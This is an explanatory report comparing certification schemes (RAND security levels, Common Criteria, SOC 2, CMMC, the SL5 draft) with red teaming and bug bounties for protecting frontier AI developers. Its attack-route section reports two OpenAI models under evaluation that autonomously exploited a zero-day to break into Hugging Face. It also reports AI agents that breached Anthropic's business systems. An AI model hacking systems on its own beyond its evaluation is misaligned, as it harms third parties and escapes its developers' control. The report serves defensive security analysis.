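# Certifying AI developers' security or testing it continuously by attack

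## What has to be protected at an AI developer, and how can outsiders check it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the state of the art, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Criminals, rival companies and governments all have reasons to steal what such a company holds, or to tamper with it. Customers, insurers and regulators want to know how well the company protects itself, but they cannot easily find out, because much of the relevant detail is confidential for good reason and takes an expert to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that publishing more information will not solve this, and that independent experts need to see non-public material for everyone else.

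Two proposals aim to give outsiders assurance, meaning justified confidence that a security claim is true. In certification, an independent body compares the developer's security with a written standard and, if the developer meets it, formally says so. In continuous testing, testers repeatedly attack the developer, with its permission, to find weaknesses in its security.

### What there is to steal or damage

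The best-known target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, explains why they deserve special protection. Weights are the result of all the computing power, data and research that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only enough computing power to run the model, plus its architecture (the layout of the network), which the weights may reveal. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on defending AI developers against governments, pointed out in the talk *Security* (2025) that a thief can also remove the safety training the developer added before release.

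Training methods are smaller than model weights and harder to protect. They are also valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes and can stay on a few guarded servers, so a defender has some chance of noticing someone copying them out. But a training method can fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and it also sits in documents, on screens and in researchers' heads.

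Instead of stealing a model, an attacker may prefer to damage it by corrupting the training data or the model itself. Thiergart worries about covert sabotage that gradually reduces performance and wastes the developer's resources. Even a rival that has caught up and has little left to steal could gain from setting a competitor back.

### The ways in

RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, in nine categories, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. Five of these show the range.

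Software flaws are the most familiar way in. The break-in at LastPass, a password manager, started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix had come out. Zero-days are harder to defend against because the people who could fix them don't know they exist. One was used in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Selane (2026) in *Rogue AI models exploited zero-day flaw to hack Hugging Face, OpenAI reveals*. OpenAI acknowledged that two AI models it was evaluating had carried out the attack on their own, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*.

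Attackers can also log in with stolen credentials, such as an employee's password. They often get these by deceiving the employee, usually through phishing (sending deceptive messages). Operation Aurora, an attack that compromised trade secrets of Google and other American companies, relied on a targeted phishing campaign. RAND lists this attack under running unauthorised code, which overlaps with credential theft because phishing can be used to plant software as well as to collect passwords.

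Attackers can bypass a company's own defences by going through its suppliers. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached meeting records, salary data and staff chat about advanced models, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which relayed the Washington Post. The same article includes Anthropic's account that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking the company's own software and failed, and that the researchers reached no model weights and no code of its AI systems.

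Insiders can take secrets without breaking in. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. The remaining route is physical entry, which an employee may also use. Prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recorder behind the television in a conference room that the engineer had no authority to use, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had taken weights or source code. A recorder would be better suited to capturing training methods, which people discuss aloud, than to stealing terabytes of weights.

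These routes are largely independent. A developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten extra copy, so checking one route is not enough. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, because those attacks rely mainly on the defender's mistakes.

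### RAND's attackers and Security Levels

Calling a developer "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It also defined five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the class with the same number. The sizes below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

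| Class and typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: hobbyist hackers | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: individual professional hackers | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional attacks |
| OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Several months | $1 million | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
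| OC4: leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4: likely stops most of their standard operations |
| OC5: the most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The classes describe operations, so one government can appear in two of them. The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only operations against the few targets that matter most to them. Both count here as state-level attacks. The budgets exclude what the attacker already owns. For a state that has spent decades building infrastructure and collecting zero-days, the budget includes only the extra cost of using them again.

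RAND's wording weakens from "can likely thwart" at SL1 to "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" at SL5. The experts behind it agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

A claim such as "this company is at SL3" is ambiguous unless it specifies which assets the level covers. RAND's original scale covers only the theft of weights and excludes tampering with models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for training methods, so a company could reasonably be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. RAND also lists measures for each level but describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a certifier would have to turn them into testable requirements before certifying against them.

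### Six ways of checking

Certification ends in a formal statement that an organisation or product met a written standard when an independent body assessed it. An audit is an examination that may or may not lead to such a statement. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to determine whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets the relevant standards. An auditor may therefore test a claim that isn't in any standard, such as that only a certain number of employees can read the model weights.

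The other four methods involve attacks. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined system, such as a single customer-facing service, within a limited time. The testers usually look for as many flaws as they can. A red team has a broader task. The *red team* entry in the glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, describes a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack against an enterprise, to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* entry describes the defenders, called the blue team, holding out over a significant period in realistic conditions. Red teams often work without the defenders' knowledge, partly to learn whether anyone notices. In both methods, the parties agree rules of engagement beforehand, which set out what the testers may attack, how and when.

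A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws under published rules. Cathedral entered Anthropic's systems under one. Anthropic then accused Cathedral of not fully following the rules and of not disclosing everything it had done inside, 凤凰网 reported, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the minimum. A government penetration exercise is an authorised attack that state agencies carry out with their own tools and intelligence. Thiergart has suggested that policymakers support red teaming by the intelligence community, whose members know from practice how a state attacks.

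Here a red team always attacks the company and its infrastructure. Developers also use "red teaming" for tests of a model's behaviour, in which testers try to make the model give dangerous help or ignore its instructions. This double meaning causes much confusion. A model could pass every behavioural test while its weights sat on an unguarded server. The Hugging Face incident falls between the two meanings, because it began as an evaluation of models and ended as a break-in at a company.

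### Three choices that get mixed together

People tend to frame the issue as certification versus red teaming. That bundles three choices which a government or an insurer could make separately.

How often to check is a separate question from whether to check by attack. A point-in-time check describes a system only on the date of the assessment or over the period it covers. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so fast that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They would combine periodic deep reviews of slow-moving things such as governance with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and with automated monitoring of things such as drifting configurations. Such monitoring is continuous but involves no attack. A yearly penetration test is a real attack, but it is still a point-in-time check, like a certificate.

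Checks also differ in the kind of evidence they use. A checker can use policies, access logs, interviews and machine settings to check whether the company followed rules, or can look at what happened when somebody attacked. An attack can reveal a path that the rules don't cover. It also tests the company's response. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. But the Cathedral case provides little evidence about how well the weights are protected. A few days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software is a short effort by RAND's measures, although RAND counted human labour, and it is hard to say how many people it would take to match a team of AI agents.

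The remaining choice is who picks and pays the checker, because a company that does both can look for a lenient firm or exclude systems it doesn't want examined. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can already substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. A hired red team has the same problem, since the company signs its contract and agrees its rules of engagement.

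| Method | How often | Main evidence | Who usually picks and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Point-in-time, with renewals | Rules followed; the standard can also require attacks | The company, unless a regulator appoints the certifier |
| Audit | Usually periodic; parts can run continuously | Rules followed and claims verified; can include attacks | The company, unless others appoint the auditor |
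| Penetration test | Point-in-time, often yearly | Attacks on a defined system | The company |
| Red team | A campaign, or a standing team | Attacks on the whole organisation | The company, unless a regulator sets the terms |
| Bug bounty | Continuous while the offer stands | Attacks within published rules | The company pays and judges; the attackers choose themselves |
| Government exercise | One-off or repeated | Attacks with state tools and intelligence | The state |

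The usual complaints about certificates support different remedies. If certificates become outdated, the remedy is more frequent checking, which could mean more frequent audits. If a company can keep tidy records while its defences are weak, testing by attack is the better remedy, even if it happens only occasionally. Distrust of checkers hired by the company is an argument for having an outsider appoint them, and it applies to red teams as much as to auditors.

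RAND's lists of measures draw on both certification and testing by attack. SL2 calls for outside reviews and a bug bounty. SL3 adds NIST SP 800-171, a government standard for protecting sensitive information, along with ongoing penetration testing and an elite external red team with access to the system's design and code. At SL4 the developer must meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for cloud services, and also stage attempts to smuggle out its own weights.

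## What would certifying a developer's security involve?

A certifier needs requirements that an assessor can judge as met or unmet. "The weights are well protected" is too vague to check. "No employee acting alone can copy the weights out of the training cluster" is easier to check, though someone still has to define the cluster and decide how the assessor will test the claim. Turning RAND's lists of measures into a certification would mean writing requirements, definitions and tests for every measure, then deciding who checks, how often, and what happens when the company changes something.

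The fullest existing model is Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Governments in North America and Europe merged their national schemes into it in the 1990s, and laboratories now use it to evaluate smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. Because it certifies products, it couldn't certify a whole AI developer. It could more plausibly certify the system on which a developer stores its weights and runs its models.

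### From standard to renewal

Common Criteria is a catalogue of security functions that a product might have, such as logging events or protecting encryption keys, and of checks that an evaluator might carry out. Buyers, vendors or governments pick from both to write a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for one type of product. Firewalls have a profile, but apparently nobody has written one for systems that hold model weights, so certifying those systems would start with writing one.

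The vendor then sets the scope in a document called the security target. It specifies the exact version and configuration of the system to be evaluated and lists the threats the system should counter. It also lists assumptions about the system's surroundings, which can matter more than anything else in the document. For a system that stores model weights, the security target might assume that administrators are trustworthy and that guards protect the building. Evaluators would then test neither assumption, although RAND lists both insiders and physical entry as ways to reach the weights.

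The vendor gives the evaluators design documents, user instructions, its own test results and, from the middle levels of the scheme upwards, source code. The evaluators rerun some of the vendor's tests and run their own. They may also visit the sites where the vendor builds the product to see how it protects the design and code from tampering.

The assessor is a commercial laboratory that the vendor chooses and pays. A national body licenses the laboratory, reviews its work and makes the final decision. That body is the information security agency, BSI, in Germany and a programme run by the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States. The laboratory gives a verdict on each item, and the vendor normally gets a chance to fix any problems it finds. If every item passes, the national body issues a certificate and a public report on what the laboratory examined.

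Certificates usually last up to five years, but they cover only the version that the laboratory evaluated. When the vendor changes the product, it sends the national body an analysis of the effect on security. The body can extend the certificate to a minor change based on that analysis, but the laboratory has to evaluate the product again after a major one. Handling changes would be the hardest step to adapt to a frontier developer, because its engineers change their training and serving software all the time, while a smart card's software may stay the same for years. A workable scheme would have to state in advance which changes need a new examination, or cover only the parts that change slowly.

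### Attacks inside an evaluation

Common Criteria already includes penetration testing. How much depends on the evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7.

| Level | Official description | Attacker that the product must resist in testing |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Enhanced-basic |
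| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | High |

Unlike RAND's Security Levels, an assurance level mainly describes how closely evaluators examined a product, so a product with very few security functions can reach a high level. The American scheme has largely stopped using these levels and evaluates products against protection profiles, each with its own checks.

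Evaluators carry out the attacks in a step called vulnerability analysis. At EAL1 they search public sources for flaws known in similar products and try the ones that might apply. From EAL2 they also study the product's design for unpublished weaknesses, and from EAL4 they use the source code as well, then try to exploit what they find. The verdict depends on whether an attacker of the given strength could succeed, which evaluators judge by scoring factors such as the time, expertise and equipment an attack would need. If a flaw would take a stronger attacker, they record it as a residual vulnerability and the product can still pass.

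A developer that went through something like Common Criteria would face real attempts to break its system. But the evaluators would attack one system in a known configuration, probably in a laboratory, with no defenders watching for them. They wouldn't phish an engineer to get at the stored model weights, and they wouldn't learn whether the security team notices intruders.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attest

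Anthropic and OpenAI already offer business customers two kinds of assurance document, a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. Both are much less demanding than Common Criteria, and neither was designed with the theft of model weights in mind.

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and the assessor is an accounting firm. The company describes a system and the controls it has chosen for that system. The accountants compare these with general criteria for security and, if the company wants, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the correct processing of data. In a Type 1 report, they give an opinion on whether the description is accurate and the controls are suitably designed as of a single date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

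Suppose a company promises to close a departing employee's accounts within a day. For a Type 1 report, the accountants would check that the company has a procedure that could achieve this. For a Type 2 report, they would sample the employees who left during the period and compare their last working days with the account records. They would list any late closures as exceptions, which customers can read. Strictly speaking, a SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion, not a certificate, and a company with some exceptions can still receive a favourable opinion.

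ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the processes a company uses to identify its security risks, decide how to handle them and check that it has done so. The company compares its decisions with a list of 93 controls and explains any it leaves out. An accredited certifier first reviews the documents and then examines how the company works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year in between. It attests that the management system meets the standard, so a company could in principle accept the risk that a foreign government steals its model weights, document that decision properly and keep its certificate.

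Neither scheme specifies an attacker or requires the assessor to attempt a break-in, although companies often submit penetration tests as evidence. The company also sets the scope, so an accurate SOC 2 report on its paid service could leave out the cluster where it trains its next model. Nobody can therefore translate either document into one of RAND's levels. Both do give some assurance about routine security practices, such as closing old accounts and reviewing who has access to what, which matter because even amateurs can exploit lapses in them.

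### The Pentagon's route: Section 1513 and CMMC

The closest thing to a legal mandate for certifying AI developers is Section 1513 of the US defence policy act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The AGORA database of AI legislation includes the text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires, and to amend the procurement rules or take similar action to require contractors to follow it.

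The law covers much of what a thief or saboteur would want, including model weights, source code, training data and details of development methods. The framework must deal with insiders, supply chains, tampering and theft, and prioritize the most capable AI systems. Its strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's national security systems, which handle intelligence, military command and other classified work. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which leaves the Pentagon considerable room to require less.

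The framework must, "to the maximum extent feasible", extend existing schemes. These include the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's programme for checking that its suppliers protect the government information they hold.

| CMMC level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Assessor | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor itself | Every year |
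| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret | 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor itself or a private assessment firm, depending on the contract | Every three years, with a yearly affirmation |
| 3 | Controlled information on high-priority programmes | Level 2 plus 24 requirements against advanced attackers | A government assessment centre | Every three years, with a yearly affirmation |

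At Level 2, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it fails to meet, so its score can fall to minus 203. A contractor that scores at least 88 and meets all of the most important requirements can get a conditional pass, with 180 days to meet the rest. In the yearly affirmation, a senior official confirms that the contractor still complies.

CMMC would need substantial changes before it could protect a model. It protects the government's information, but a developer's weights are the developer's own property. A developer might therefore pass Level 2 for the part of its network that handles Pentagon documents without the assessor ever looking at the weights. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has made a similar complaint about factories, saying that CMMC is all about data and does not address the resilience of a manufacturing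 line (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

The programme's private assessments were due to become a standard condition of contracts involving controlled information on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that phase on 13 July, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). Self-assessments stayed in force, according to the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now also called. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thought the department could still demand private assessment at its discretion, while another firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), expected officials to remove it from existing contracts and open tenders. The second reading fits better with the implementing memos, which told contracting officers to allow only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log by Secureframe, which sells compliance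 software.

The reasons for the suspension mostly concerned small firms. According to official estimates reported by Secureframe, third-party certification costs a small business about $593,800, compared with $388,600 for a self-assessment. By March 2026 there were 103 authorised assessment firms and 1,074 Level 2 certificates, in an industry of at least 200,000 organisations. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, had already criticised the Pentagon for not documenting how it would cope with a shortage of private assessors.

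These problems would be much smaller for frontier AI, which has only a few developers to assess. A proper assessment of one would cost far more than $593,800, but that sum is less than one percent of what OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4. The difficulty would be finding assessors who understand training clusters and whom the developers would trust with access to them. Davies also objected that compliance is "a point-in-time check", while the Pentagon wants something continuous. That objection applies to AI companies at least as much as to small manufacturers.

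As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the AI framework. It owed Congress a progress update by 16 June, but that update may not be public. Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and was not finalised until autumn 2025, so an AI version that took as long would arrive in about 2031. In late October the task force reviewing CMMC outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). If private assessment does not return, an AI framework built on CMMC would rely on developers assessing themselves, with government assessors checking a selection.

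Section 6601 of the same act instructs the head of the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* notes that companies will be able to receive it in classified and unclassified forms. The guidance could give people designing a certification scheme better information about state attackers than they can get from public sources.

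### What an assessor would inspect under the SL5 draft

The most detailed attempt at a standard for frontier developers is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, published it as a preliminary draft in March after working with security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. It aims to let developers reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips, and leaves most ordinary controls to later versions.

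Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 requirements as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to run a test. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for a particular use. A developer that already follows the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 would add. The overlay gives no procedures for assessing compliance, but an assessor could use the three methods in SP 800-53A, NIST's companion to the catalogue: examining documents and equipment, interviewing staff, and testing.

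Under the draft, the most important models stay inside "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. One control, SC-7(10), is meant to stop anyone from smuggling data out. The draft calls for hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying a model would take too long to be practical even if nobody noticed. For example, copying two terabytes of model weights at one megabit per second would take about 185 days. The draft does not specify the limit.

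An assessor would inspect the device that enforces the limit on data leaving the enclave and confirm that software cannot change it. The assessor would also trace every other cable out of the enclave, because one forgotten maintenance line would defeat the limit. The assessor could then measure the traffic at full load, compare the limit with the size of the smallest protected model, and inspect the results of the data-smuggling tests that NIST's text already requires. Larger transfers may leave on encrypted drives, so the records of those drives need checking too. Few security claims are this easy to measure, but the limit works only if the weights are much bigger than the output that has to leave the enclave. It would do little to protect training methods, which are far smaller than the weights.

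Control AC-3(2) requires two people to approve sensitive actions. The draft applies this particularly to work with protected models and the keys that guard them, and one of the two must be a custodian, an employee with the highest level of vetting. An assessor could ask an administrator to attempt such an action alone and see whether the system blocks it. The logs should show two different people behind each past approval. The assessor should also find out who manages the approval system itself, since an administrator who can add a second identity could approve anything alone. One weakness is that each developer decides which actions need two people, so two companies could both pass with very different lists.

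SR-5(2) requires developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host computer cannot read the chip's protected memory, that the chip can prove its identity and state cryptographically, and that it rejects firmware without a valid signature. An assessor could pick chips from the racks and repeat the tests, though the draft does not set a sample size. Developers might struggle to buy chips that meet the whole standard. Thiergart and colleagues observe that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the computer's main processor, which the draft would exclude, and that commercial chip makers do not design against physical attack.

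The draft does not yet provide for independent certification. Its building rules come from those for American intelligence facilities, but the developer's own chief security officer or site manager can approve the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. They would need to settle that before an outsider could rely on a claim of SL5.

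### The best case for certification

Like an attacker, a red team needs only one way in. If it reaches the weights through a careless supplier, it has done its job, even if it never checked the locks, the chips or the vetting of staff. An assessor with a list has to check all of these, which matters most for routes that testers seldom try, such as bribing an employee or altering a chip before delivery. A list can also omit things, but everyone can read it and argue for additions.

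Certificates against a common list of requirements are also easier to compare than red team reports, as long as their scopes match. Red team reports on two companies differ in the testers' skill, time and permitted targets, so a buyer can't easily tell which company is safer. Common certificates can also reduce repeated checks. Around thirty countries recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, at least at the lower levels or for agreed protection profiles, so vendors don't have to repeat the evaluation in each country. Large defence companies use CMMC similarly. Secureframe reports that Lockheed Martin lets suppliers with a Level 2 assessment skip the company's own survey of their cyber risks.

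Written requirements are also easier to enforce. In June 2026 LOGZONE, a contractor in Alabama, agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had billed the US Navy while failing to meet the cybersecurity terms of its contracts. Government assessors had scored it at minus 170 on a scale that runs down to minus 203. The contracts contained a standard and the government could show how far short the company fell, so the case did not depend on a certificate or a break-in. A regulator with only a red team's report would first have to argue how much security the company was obliged to provide.

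Certification is useful against careless developers if it is enforced. The developers that invite the best attackers are likely to be the ones that already take security seriously, while a careless rival can decline. If a certificate is a condition of selling to the Pentagon, or of operating at all, the careless company has to reach the minimum as well. Defenders of CMMC make a related argument about the whole defence industry. Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposed loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*. Assessment firms, which have a financial interest in the answer, asked Davies how the department would prove without them that its suppliers follow the rules, and Davies conceded that the question was still unresolved. Section 1513 would set such a minimum only for companies that supply AI to the Pentagon, although Crowell & Moring expect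 its requirements to influence the wider market.

Testing by attack is least able to match certification where security measures have long lead times, because a red team can attack only what exists. If testers discover in 2028 that a developer's chips expose the weights to the host computer, or that its data centre leaks readable radio signals, the developer may need years to replace them. Chip makers have to include security features before they finalise a design, and shielding is far easier to build into a wall than to add later. If a standard is published early enough, developers can write its requirements into their contracts with chip makers and builders.

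## What does continuous adversarial testing involve?

A developer hires a red team to imitate attackers. Like attackers, the team starts from a goal, whereas a certifier starts from a list of requirements. At a frontier developer, a typical goal would be to copy the newest model's weights without anyone noticing. The team tries to reach it by any route the agreed rules allow. Testing becomes continuous when the developer keeps setting new goals as its systems change, and runs other kinds of attack in between, such as a bug bounty or automated attacks by AI agents.

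### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose a developer hires an outside red team for three months. They first agree on a specific objective. Sending the real weights across the internet could expose them to a real thief, so the developer creates a dummy file of the same size, stores it beside the weights under the same protection, and asks the team to get it out. With a vaguer objective, such as "test our security", the testers could spend three months on the easiest systems and never try to reach the weights.

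The next step is to set the rules of engagement. These usually forbid testers from attacking some systems, such as those that hold customers' conversations, and from taking some actions, such as threatening an employee or crashing a paid service. They also name a small control group inside the company who know about the exercise and can stop it, while the rest of the security staff don't know. Whatever the rules exclude goes untested, so a developer can easily use them to make its security look better than it is.

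The rules also have to specify who can authorise each attack. In 2019 police in Iowa arrested two testers from the security firm Coalfire inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them to break in, but the county sheriff disputed its right to do so, and prosecutors took months to drop the charges. Similarly, an AI developer that rents computers from a cloud company can't authorise an attack on the cloud company's own systems.

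The testers then gather intelligence. They may spend weeks reading job adverts that mention the software the developer uses, employees' public profiles, lists of suppliers and passwords leaked from other companies. A real attacker would do the same but have more time, and a state would also have better sources. Developers often shorten this stage by giving the testers some of the information, because they pay them by the day.

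The team next tries to get a foothold, such as an ordinary employee's account. If it keeps failing, the control group can give it an employee's laptop and let the exercise continue, which testers call an assumed breach. The handover is useful because in a company with thousands of staff somebody will eventually open a malicious message, and the developer mostly needs to know what would happen afterwards.

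An ordinary account seldom gives access to model weights, so the testers look for ways to reach accounts and machines with more access. Many of the most useful findings come from this stage, because each step can look harmless to the person responsible for it. For example, one engineer might leave a test account open, and another team might have given all test accounts access to a storage system. Together these mistakes can expose the weights, even though neither would do so by itself.

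Meanwhile, the defenders may notice the intruder, or see an alert and dismiss it as a false alarm. If they respond, the control group usually lets them continue until they are about to call the police or shut down something expensive. Some red teams deliberately make themselves easier to detect near the end to learn what triggers an alarm.

Afterwards the testers write a timeline of everything they did, and the defenders compare it with their logs. The comparison shows how long the testers were inside before the first alert, and how long the defenders then took to remove them. The two teams often replay the attack together so that the defenders can add an alarm for each step they missed. The finished report would be very useful to a thief, so developers guard it closely, and customers or regulators rarely see more than a summary.

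Repair often takes longer than the attack. Closing the open test account would block the testers' path, but anybody could still create another one without review. The team therefore tries variations as well as the original path when it retests. The next engagement might have a different goal, such as corrupting training data, or begin with a tester posing as a dishonest employee.

### How a bug bounty differs

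In a bug bounty, the company publishes a list of products and systems that outsiders may test and pays the first person to report each flaw. This is cheap for the company because it pays only for results, but a researcher can work for a month and earn nothing. Researchers pick targets by what they expect to earn for their time, so obscure systems that take weeks to understand get little attention unless the reward is large.

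Bounty hunters also face more legal risk than a red team, which works under a contract, because entering a computer without permission is a crime in most countries. Bounty programmes therefore usually offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has also told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. However, a safe harbour may not protect someone who breaks a rule by accident, and a company cannot waive its suppliers' right to take legal action.

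Most bounty programmes ban deceiving employees, entering buildings and overloading services. They also tell researchers to stop once they have shown that a flaw exists. As a result, they mainly find single flaws in public-facing systems, such as a web page that shows one customer another's records. They are unlikely to uncover a chain of small mistakes that leads from a deceived engineer to the model weights, because deceiving the engineer would usually break the rules.

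Within those limits, bounties can be good value. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Each programme cost roughly as much as one more member of the browser's security team, yet it accounted for about a quarter of the flaws that the company fixed and announced. Browsers suit bounties unusually well because anyone can install one and test it at home, which outsiders can't do with a training cluster.

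Returns tend to fall as a programme ages. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for companies. A researcher who had found one flaw became less and less likely to find more in the same programme, and many moved on to newly launched programmes where easy flaws remained. They concluded that companies need to keep attracting new researchers.

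Raising bounties seems to help only a little. *Hacking for Good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), which also used HackerOne data, estimated that a 10 percent rise in bounties brings only 1 to 2 percent more valid reports. It too found that older programmes receive fewer reports. This decline is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the company has fixed most of its flaws or that researchers have lost interest.

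### What developers do now

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) describes a partnership with SpecterOps, a firm that specialises in simulated attacks. SpecterOps continuously attacks OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems to find weaknesses and improve detection and response. This testing is broader than most penetration tests, but OpenAI did not say whether the testers may target model weights, and it published no results with the announcement.

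OpenAI has also raised its bug bounty payments twice.

| Date | Highest payment | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $20,000 | The programme opens on the platform Bugcrowd |
| March 2025 | $100,000 | For exceptional critical flaws; temporary bonuses for access-control flaws |
| November 2026 | $172,000, including bonuses | Base ceiling stays at $100,000; up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT |

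The programme rewarded 209 reports in its first two years, or about nine a month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). The November 2026 increase mattered more for ordinary findings than for the best ones. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the payment ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. If Sridhar and Ng's estimate held for such a large change, quadrupling the payments would bring only about 15 to 30 percent more reports.

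Other changes may have a larger effect. OpenAI added a five-tier loyalty scheme, which could discourage researchers from leaving for newer programmes. It also added separate bonus pools for testing newly launched features, which give researchers new material. OpenAI pays extra for high-quality reports because a reliable demonstration of a flaw saves its engineers time.

OpenAI has also begun using its own models to attack its own systems. In *The Defender's Window*, its president, Brockman, acknowledged that the Hugging Face break-in showed OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks. OpenAI organised a "security sprint", an all-hands effort that took priority over everything except critical business operations. It is now building a permanent version called the Defense Factory, according to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*. The Defense Factory maps the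 company's systems, searches them for flaws, reproduces each flaw to confirm it is real, assigns it to someone to fix and verifies the repair.

The models also look for excessive permissions and unintended connections between systems, which a red team exploits once it is inside. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* adds that AI sorts almost all security alerts before a human analyst sees them, while people remain responsible for high-impact decisions.

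On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced plans for another sprint, in which researchers from Cathedral would work alongside OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's models. This should help them find and fix flaws quickly, but it probably won't show whether OpenAI's defenders would notice an unexpected intruder.

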